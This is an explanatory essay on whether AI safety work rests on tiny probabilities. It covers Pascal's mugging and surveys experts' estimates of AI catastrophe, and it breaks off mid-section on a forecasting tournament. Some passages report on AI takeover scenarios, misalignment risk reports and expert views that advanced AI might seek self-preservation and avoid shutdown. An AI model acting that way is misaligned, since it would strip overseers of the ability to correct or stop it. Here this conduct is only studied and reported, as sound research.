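# How Likely AI Safety Researchers Think Catastrophe Is, and Whether Their Work Rests on Tiny Probabilities

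## The charge that AI safety is a Pascalian bet, and the usual reply

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its potential. Since at least the early 2010s, critics have objected that this work is a bet on a minute chance of an enormous payoff. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a man hands his wallet to an obvious liar because the promised reward is so large that the expected value favors paying. Defenders usually answer that they put the risk at something like one in ten or one in a hundred, which is not minute. The two sides often have different probabilities in mind, and telling them apart requires a little decision theory.

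### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A £2 raffle ticket with a one in twenty chance of winning £100 returns £5 on average, so buying it has an expected value of £3. A £2 ticket with a one in twenty million chance of winning £100 million also returns £5 on average, so someone who goes by expected money alone must regard the two tickets as equally good.

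Plenty of people would buy the first ticket but not the second. This is partly because the hundred-millionth pound benefits its owner less than the first. Philosophers rule out this effect by counting in units of value itself, such as happy days or lives saved, and assuming that each unit is worth as much as the one before. Even then, tiny chances of huge prizes make people uncomfortable.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal applied this kind of reasoning to belief in God. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a version in which a believer gains an eternity of bliss if God exists and loses some tedious hours of prayer if God does not, while an unbeliever risks an eternity of punishment. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief is the better bet however unlikely God's existence is. The best-known objection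 is that there are too many possible gods. One might damn Christians and another might reward only atheists, so both belief and disbelief could have infinite payoffs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of an early AI safety organisation, described a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

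Yudkowsky argued that a standard way of assigning probabilities does not make an absurd threat improbable enough to offset the number of victims. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, halves the starting probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. Suppose that one more arrow adds ten bits to the program. The probability then falls about a thousandfold, while the step from 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion, and the next step multiplies it by a number too large to write out.

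Yudkowsky did not recommend paying the stranger. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality, and he offered the case to philosophers as a problem he could not solve. He worried about a machine that faithfully multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous stakes and lacked the human urge to dismiss the stranger.

Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, made the sums easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man will do so. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100. His probability drops as the promise grows,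 which so far gives him a sensible reason to refuse.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. That concession ruins him, because he has fixed the probability before hearing the promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸, and the sum comes out as follows:

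10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had put the odds at one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days and produced the same expected surplus. Pascal cannot object that the deal relies on infinity either, because every number in it is finite. Choices are called "Pascalian", after such cases, when they look right only because someone has multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous stake.

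### How the charge reached AI safety

Yudkowsky soon complained that people used the comparison too freely. His *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) describes a lunch at which he said that humanity might have an infinite future, and that losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replied that the wager fails because its probability is tiny and because rival gods offer opposite payoffs, not because its payoff is large. He thought his critics were inferring a tiny probability from the large payoff.

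Some supporters of AI safety had nonetheless argued in the way the charge describes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled the years from 2007 to 2011 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that most of the supporters he had met of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), argued mainly that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He also recalled that MIRI itself consistently opposed such arguments. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) rejected the supporters' argument along with much else about the organisation.

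In the same year the computer scientist Nick Szabo made a related complaint about what he called "Pascal's scams", and confirmed that he was talking about people who expect a technological singularity. He objected as much to the poor evidence behind their probabilities as to how small the probabilities were. The odds in a lottery are small but well defined, whereas in the real world, Szabo argued, a low probability estimate almost always reflects poor evidence. Sceptics therefore have no obligation to refute a half-plausible catastrophe that someone comes up with, or to pay to prevent it.

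The best-known statement of the charge came from the journalist Dylan Matthews, in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and worried that it was turning from global poverty towards AI. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces the common answer when he pressed them, which was that even a very small likelihood of reducing the risk from AI would outweigh poverty relief, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it, a figure from Bostrom. Matthews replied that, by the same reasoning, one should pay a wizard who announces that humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 for a spell.

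Matthews's second objection was closer to Szabo's. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, or by an amount nearly fifty orders of magnitude smaller. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, the donation is enormously valuable under the first figure but worthless under the second. Matthews doubted that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which was right.

### The usual reply

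The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015). He agreed that the argument from astronomical stakes is philosophically shaky, but said that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on it or use it very often. This is hard to reconcile with what Karnofsky and Matthews heard from supporters, though it fits what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky reported about MIRI. Alexander also argued that the smaller of Matthews's two figures was not a serious estimate. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous machine who, within moments, encounters a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb, while holding a second consecutive winning lottery ticket on the day of a tied presidential election. He multiplied the odds to get about 10⁻⁶⁵, which he considered more likely than Matthews's figure for the donation. The example is a good reason not to add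 zeros arbitrarily, but it leaves a very wide range of possible answers between 10⁻¹⁷ and one in a hundred.

In *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), Ryan Carey conceded that people at the conference had used a Pascalian argument. But he pointed out that Matthews had given no reason to think the likelihood of useful safety research was below one in a hundred. Matthews had given reasons to be uncertain whether powerful AI is possible and whether it would be dangerous, and had then treated that uncertainty as grounds for a probability near zero. Carey thought that someone who really does not know should guess closer to 50%.

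Three years earlier, Robert Wiblin had offered a different defence, which accepts that the chance of success is very small but denies that this alone is a reason to dismiss the work. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* (Wiblin 2012) puts the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Wiblin observed that nobody dismisses campaigning as a mugging on that account. He guessed that a talented person who devoted a whole life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of success only one or two orders of magnitude lower.

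In 2015 Wiblin returned to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, and said that the mugging label did not address the reasons most people in AI safety actually had. He described someone with the following beliefs:

- Humanity has a 10% chance of creating a superintelligence within the next hundred years.
- Harder and earlier work has a 30% chance of solving the safety problem.
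- A team of five, starting now and continuing through their working lives, would add one hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying 10% by 0.3% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% per member, which is about 1 in 17,000. The calculation includes no astronomical payoff. Wiblin didn't mind critics calling the numbers far too optimistic, or doubting that anyone can tell whether work done today helps or harms, but he wanted them to argue for those claims with evidence. One commenter answered that the comparison to Pascal's mugging was a fair reply to arguments from astronomical stakes, which made up most of the arguments he heard.

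The shorter reply is that a risk of 10% is not small. Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* (2013) recounts an early version of it from nuclear physics. In the 1930s Leo Szilard was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in the danger of a nuclear chain reaction, and Fermi called it a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying from pneumonia, he would get excited about it. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He thought Fermi had no physical grounds for a figure as low as ten per cent, and he rejected any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a large impact. With so many powerful technologies, he argued, there should be something to work on instead that has a medium-sized chance of helping.

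Brennan's essay is a recent version of the short reply. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within ten years. They answered 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, gave the most careful version of the reply in 2022. He wrote that most people who work on AI safety do not consider the dangers they work against extremely remote, and that Pascalian worries probably don't apply to an effort to lower a baseline risk of 1/10 or 1/100. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does the extra piece of work. Lewis thought the worries were misplaced for much smaller risks too, and proposed one in a million as a conservative threshold.

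His statement combines a claim about what people who work on AI safety believe with a claim about their reasoning. Surveys and interviews can show what they believe, but not whether those beliefs are well founded or whether trying to reduce a baseline risk of 1/10 can still be Pascalian.

### Four quantities in one product

Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that what matters is the probability that a particular action averts catastrophe, which can be tiny even when catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in a note at the end of his 2013 essay that an added dollar can only ever slightly raise the probability of a good outcome, and that the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole route to that outcome has a tiny chance of working. A commenter on Brennan's essay said the tiny probability is instead the chance that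 the future will contain septillions of people.

All of them are talking about parts of one calculation:

**expected value of one actor's work = baseline risk × fraction of that risk that work can remove × the actor's share in removing it × value at stake**

The actor may be a researcher, a donor or a government. If the actor's work cannot do harm, the product of the first three terms is the difference-making probability, the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. In Wiblin's example, the three terms are 10%, 30% and 0.2%, assuming that a superintelligence would cause catastrophe unless someone solved the safety problem. "One in ten" is a value for the first term alone. Matthews's 10⁻¹⁷ was a guess at the product of the first three, and his 10⁵² is a value for the fourth.

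The next sections take the terms in turn. They start with the baseline risk and how far to trust the estimates of it, then cover the fraction and the share, how small their product can be before a reasonable person ignores it, and the value at stake.

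## What people who work on AI safety estimate

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. The usual reply of "one in ten or one in a hundred" looks too low for this group. The size of the gap depends on the outcome and the period, because one person can, without contradiction, give a 35% probability to an AI takeover and 9% to the extinction that might follow it.

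These figures already account for the safety work that respondents expect other people to do. They therefore reasonably approximate the baseline risk without one more researcher or donor, since one person's contribution hardly changes the total.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small meeting for leaders in the field called the Summit on Existential Security. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so far above the median.

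The question does not mention AI, so respondents could also count risks such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most of the other questions were about AI, so AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but the published answers don't show how much comes from other risks.

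The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. Attendees disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. Another would not count a future in which people deliberately hand over control to a successor species that keeps many of their values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. The 25% may therefore include some futures that respondents would not call catastrophic.

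Several readers objected to the guest list. A commenter named Jan thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a few closely linked institutions, and guessed that this circle does about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Jan also complained that attendees had received memos by central members of the circle before answering. The organiser who replied accepted the first point, for an event about existential risk, but doubted the memos had swayed many people. The complaint about memos mainly concerned which problems attendees wanted to prioritise, so it matters less for the 25% estimate.

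Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry about the harms AI does today and do not expect human-level AI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

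Inviting a broader group could have moved the median either way. More AI ethicists would probably have lowered it, and more people from MIRI would almost certainly have raised it, judging by how MIRI's staff answered an earlier survey.

### Estimates from 2020 and 2021

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at one in ten, probably the best-known estimate of that size in the field. Unaligned AI means AI whose goals conflict with ours. Ord's estimate would have been higher if he had assumed that AI able to match human beings would arrive within the century, but he thought there was a substantial chance it would take longer. He also counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of humanity's potential and left very little.

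In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38%. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

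Both questions are about the future being drastically worse than it could have been, not about extinction specifically. One respondent observed that even a future far better than the present would qualify if it could have been drastically better still. Bensinger had not set a threshold, but said afterwards that he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential, a much lower threshold than Ord's. Some answers depended heavily on how the wording was interpreted. One person answered 50% to the second question, then added that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%.

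Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 researchers who named one of those organisations as their employer, 11 (58%) did so. The other eight, a large minority, put that risk at 10% or less. On the second question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those who named a different employer.

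In 2020, a different team asked a similar question of people at a wider set of organisations and received 75 responses. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time in the future, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. These estimates were lower than Bensinger's, even though the definition included deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should have raised them. The mix of people probably explains part of the difference, since only one of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The answer format may explain some of the rest, because respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let his respondents write in any number.

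### The public statements of September 2026

Numbers like these reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

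Hubinger's estimate covers a worse outcome and a much shorter period than the summit question does, so it is considerably more alarming than comparing "more than 10%" with "25%" suggests. According to the BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so there is little to check his estimate against.

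In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which repeats the figure, describes "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, from people using AI to design biological weapons to AI systems that escape human control. Amodei's phrase has no definite outcome or date attached. His number matches the summit median by coincidence.

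Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that part of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to list on the stock market (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Anthropic had that motive, since it was weeks away from a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But the motive cannot explain why researchers at universities and charities gave Bensinger similar or higher estimates five years earlier.

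Coxon thought instead that executives and senior researchers tone down in the press what they say in private. The evidence is mixed. After Bensinger published his results, one commenter compared them with about fifteen earlier estimates and found that only about three were higher. That would fit with people understating their estimates in public. But earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers than his, and the commenter was left confused about why.

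### Why "low" and "one in ten" can both be right

In the same post, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence, which he thought might arise once AI systems began to build better versions of themselves.

Anthropic's formal risk assessments make a similar judgement about present models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer. It concluded that the risk of those models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

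METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, then reviewed the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They also considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

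Their reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. If models are safe mostly because they cannot yet do very much, the rating will hold only until they can do more, and it offers little reassurance about the systems of 2030 or 2035. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes this concern more pressing. The section covers AI systems that speed up AI research, which is the process Hubinger fears. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

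Hubinger's 10% is a forecast about AI systems that do not exist yet, and it depends on guesses about how soon someone will build them and how well people will control them. The rating for current models therefore does not refute it. The forecast also does not mean that anyone using a chatbot this year has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster.

### How the outcome and the period change the number

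Hardly any two of the estimates so far are for the same event over the same years:

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what their deployers wanted | No limit | 30% (median) |
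| Wider survey, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Wider survey, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |

A comment under the summit survey makes it possible to work out how much the outcome matters for one person. A commenter posting as Buck put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about what would happen next. Greenblatt's guess was that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives:

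35% × 25% ≈ 9%

This is the probability that AI takes over within ten years and that humans then die out within three centuries of the takeover, which is the period Greenblatt's 25% covers. Greenblatt also expected about half of the people now alive to die if AI took over. On those assumptions, a typical person alive today has a roughly 18% chance of being killed as a result of a takeover that happens in the coming decade.

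Buck's p(doom) could thus be 35%, 18% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" means losing control, dying or human extinction. Hubinger is more pessimistic than Buck about extinction, even though his "more than 10%" sounds far less gloomy than 35%. He thinks extinction is at least as likely within ten years as Buck's numbers imply it is over three hundred.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, similarly separates the outcomes. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and as saying that most people could die if that happened. His forecast is also conditional, so the overall probability would depend on how likely he thinks it is that somebody builds superintelligence before the alignment work is good enough.

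Converting between periods is harder, because it requires knowing when someone expects the danger to come. Someone might give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years. If the risk stays the same in every later decade, the chance of catastrophe by 2100, about 7.4 decades away, is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. But if this person thinks the whole danger lies in the first few years of superintelligence, and those years fall within the coming decade, the figure for 2100 is also 10%.

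An estimate of the risk by 2100 also does not determine the risk over the next ten years. A respondent who said 25% by 2100 would put the ten-year risk at about 4% if they thought it was spread evenly, and at up to 25% if they thought it all came early. The summit's organisers asked when attendees expected artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033, and people who expected it sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of existential risk. This suggests that many attendees see much of the danger as fairly near, but does not establish it, because a catastrophe could come months or decades after such AI is built.

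The 2020 survey, unusually, asked about two periods. The median estimate was 5% for the next fifty years and 10% for all time, so the choice of period alone could change the reported figure by a factor of two.

### Who goes into the field

People mostly choose to work on AI safety because they already think the risk is high. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan offers this as a reason to discount the high figures that interviewees in the field gave for extinction within a decade. Brennan argues that someone who studies the evidence and expects AI to cause imminent extinction will look for a job preventing it, while someone who concludes from the same evidence that AI will automate software engineering will do something else. The interviews were for a magazine article, so they give an idea of the range of opinion in the field but not of how common each view is.

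A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 people look into AI risk, and that 900 of them put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. Half of the worried people take jobs in AI safety, and so do ten of the unworried ones, perhaps because the research is interesting. A survey of these 60 AI safety workers would find a median of 20%. Among all 1,000 people, the median would be 0.1% and the average about 2%.

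Brennan describes a second effect that begins after people join. In a group where some colleagues are 99% sure of imminent extinction, a person who says 50% can feel moderate. Surveys add further selection. The summit's organisers chose whom to invite and published only the answers of people who agreed to publication, while more than 60% of those Bensinger contacted did not reply. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded, and that some respondents knew he considered the risk high.

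Because of this selection, the 59 answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent judgements would be, and other people should not simply adopt the safety researchers' median of 25% as their own baseline risk. The high estimates could still be right, since people who spend years on a subject may worry more because they know more.

It weakens the usual reply less, because that reply is mainly a claim about what people in the field believe. For existential catastrophe in the broad sense, "one in ten" is towards the low end of their views. About three quarters of the summit's respondents gave 14% or more, although the 2020 survey, which covered a wider range of organisations, had a median of exactly 10%. For extinction alone, one in ten is closer to their estimates. Hubinger's is higher, Buck's numbers work out slightly lower, and the summit attendee who estimated extinction separately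 put it under 10%.

Estimates as low as 1% are much rarer among people who work on AI safety. None of the 59 summit answers was below 5%. Brennan, a writer, guessed 1% after discounting their answers for self-selection and groupthink.

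## What AI researchers at large and trained forecasters estimate

People who don't work in AI safety give lower estimates than those who do, but their estimates are still far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions on short-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%, or about one in 260, for AI causing extinction by 2100.

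### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of the 2,778 who replied. Different random groups of respondents saw different versions of a question about extinction:

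- The first version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
- The second asked how likely the same outcome was because humans could not control advanced AI. The median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.
- The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

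Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. As in the summit survey, a minority of very high answers pulled the means well above the medians.

The second version should not have produced the highest numbers, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the gap between the two means is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the same pattern had appeared in the previous survey in 2022. Perhaps the mention of lost control gave people a concrete story to imagine. A few extra words doubled the median, and asking for odds instead of percentages can change such answers much more.

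Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to assign probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

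This group is much less skewed toward people worried about AI than the guests at the 2026 summit were. Only 15% of those with working email addresses replied, but the invitations described the subject vaguely and offered a $50 reward. The researchers found no sign of a response bias large enough to change the results much, though respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

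Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but estimates of the risk of extinction hardly changed. If respondents had based these estimates on when they expected such machines to arrive, a 13-year shift should probably have changed them a little. The 2023 survey is also three years old, and opinions that moved so far in one year may well have moved again.

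Some researchers objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of them adopted the viewpoint of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are.

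This point has some merit. Someone who has never considered the question may enter 5% just to mean "unlikely". Refusals like Dietterich's would also raise the median, though the invitations were vague enough that most people had little reason to refuse on those grounds. But about 55% of those asked said that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, so the respondents did not simply adopt the surveyors' outlook.

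### What worries AI researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London wrote to about 99,500 people who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They did not ask for probabilities, but they included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into up to three categories each. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. They concluded that AI researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology and give extinction less prominence than public debate does.

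The 3.4% is a narrow measure of concern about the dangers that AI safety researchers study. Adding answers about alignment and control, and the 1.0% about human disempowerment, raises the share to as much as 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into two of these categories. That is still a small minority, about the same as the share of answers about misinformation.

This result does not contradict the medians of 5% and 10%, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and a 95% chance of filling the next few elections with convincing fakes may well name fakes as their greatest worry, because they are nearly certain and close at hand. People filling in a blank box also write what comes to mind first, whereas a question about extinction gets answers from people who would never have brought it up.

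Grace and colleagues asked the AI Impacts respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So researchers can give extinction a median probability of 5% or 10% and still worry more about false information.

The London survey does count against a stronger claim, that AI researchers share the priorities of people who work on AI safety. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who took that figure seriously would find it hard to name job losses as their greatest worry. Evidently most researchers don't reason this way, or don't trust the probability they would give. Grace and colleagues' results fit this. Just over half of their respondents called the alignment problem very important or one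 of the most important problems in the field, and 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. But they did not generally think that working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

Among the London respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype.

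### What separates the worried from the unworried

Individual experts' estimates vary widely around the averages. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth in AI safety.

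Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overblown. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group generally wanted artificial general intelligence sooner than the second did.

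Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the argument that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The survey also covered scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

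Field offers only thin evidence for the suggestion that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and a few well-read, worried people can produce a correlation of this size on their own.

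An experiment within the survey also counts against the explanation. Field randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts, including a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear summary by a respected expert would probably have changed some opinions noticeably.

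The sceptics in the sample were milder than LeCun. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only about one in ten experts replied to Field's emails, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers might overestimate AI's power because they spend their careers on it, or underestimate its dangers because they like their work. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, therefore compared experts' estimates with those of skilled forecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

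Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts at every stage. In 2022 the organisers could not check forecasts about 2100, so for the distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. They also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

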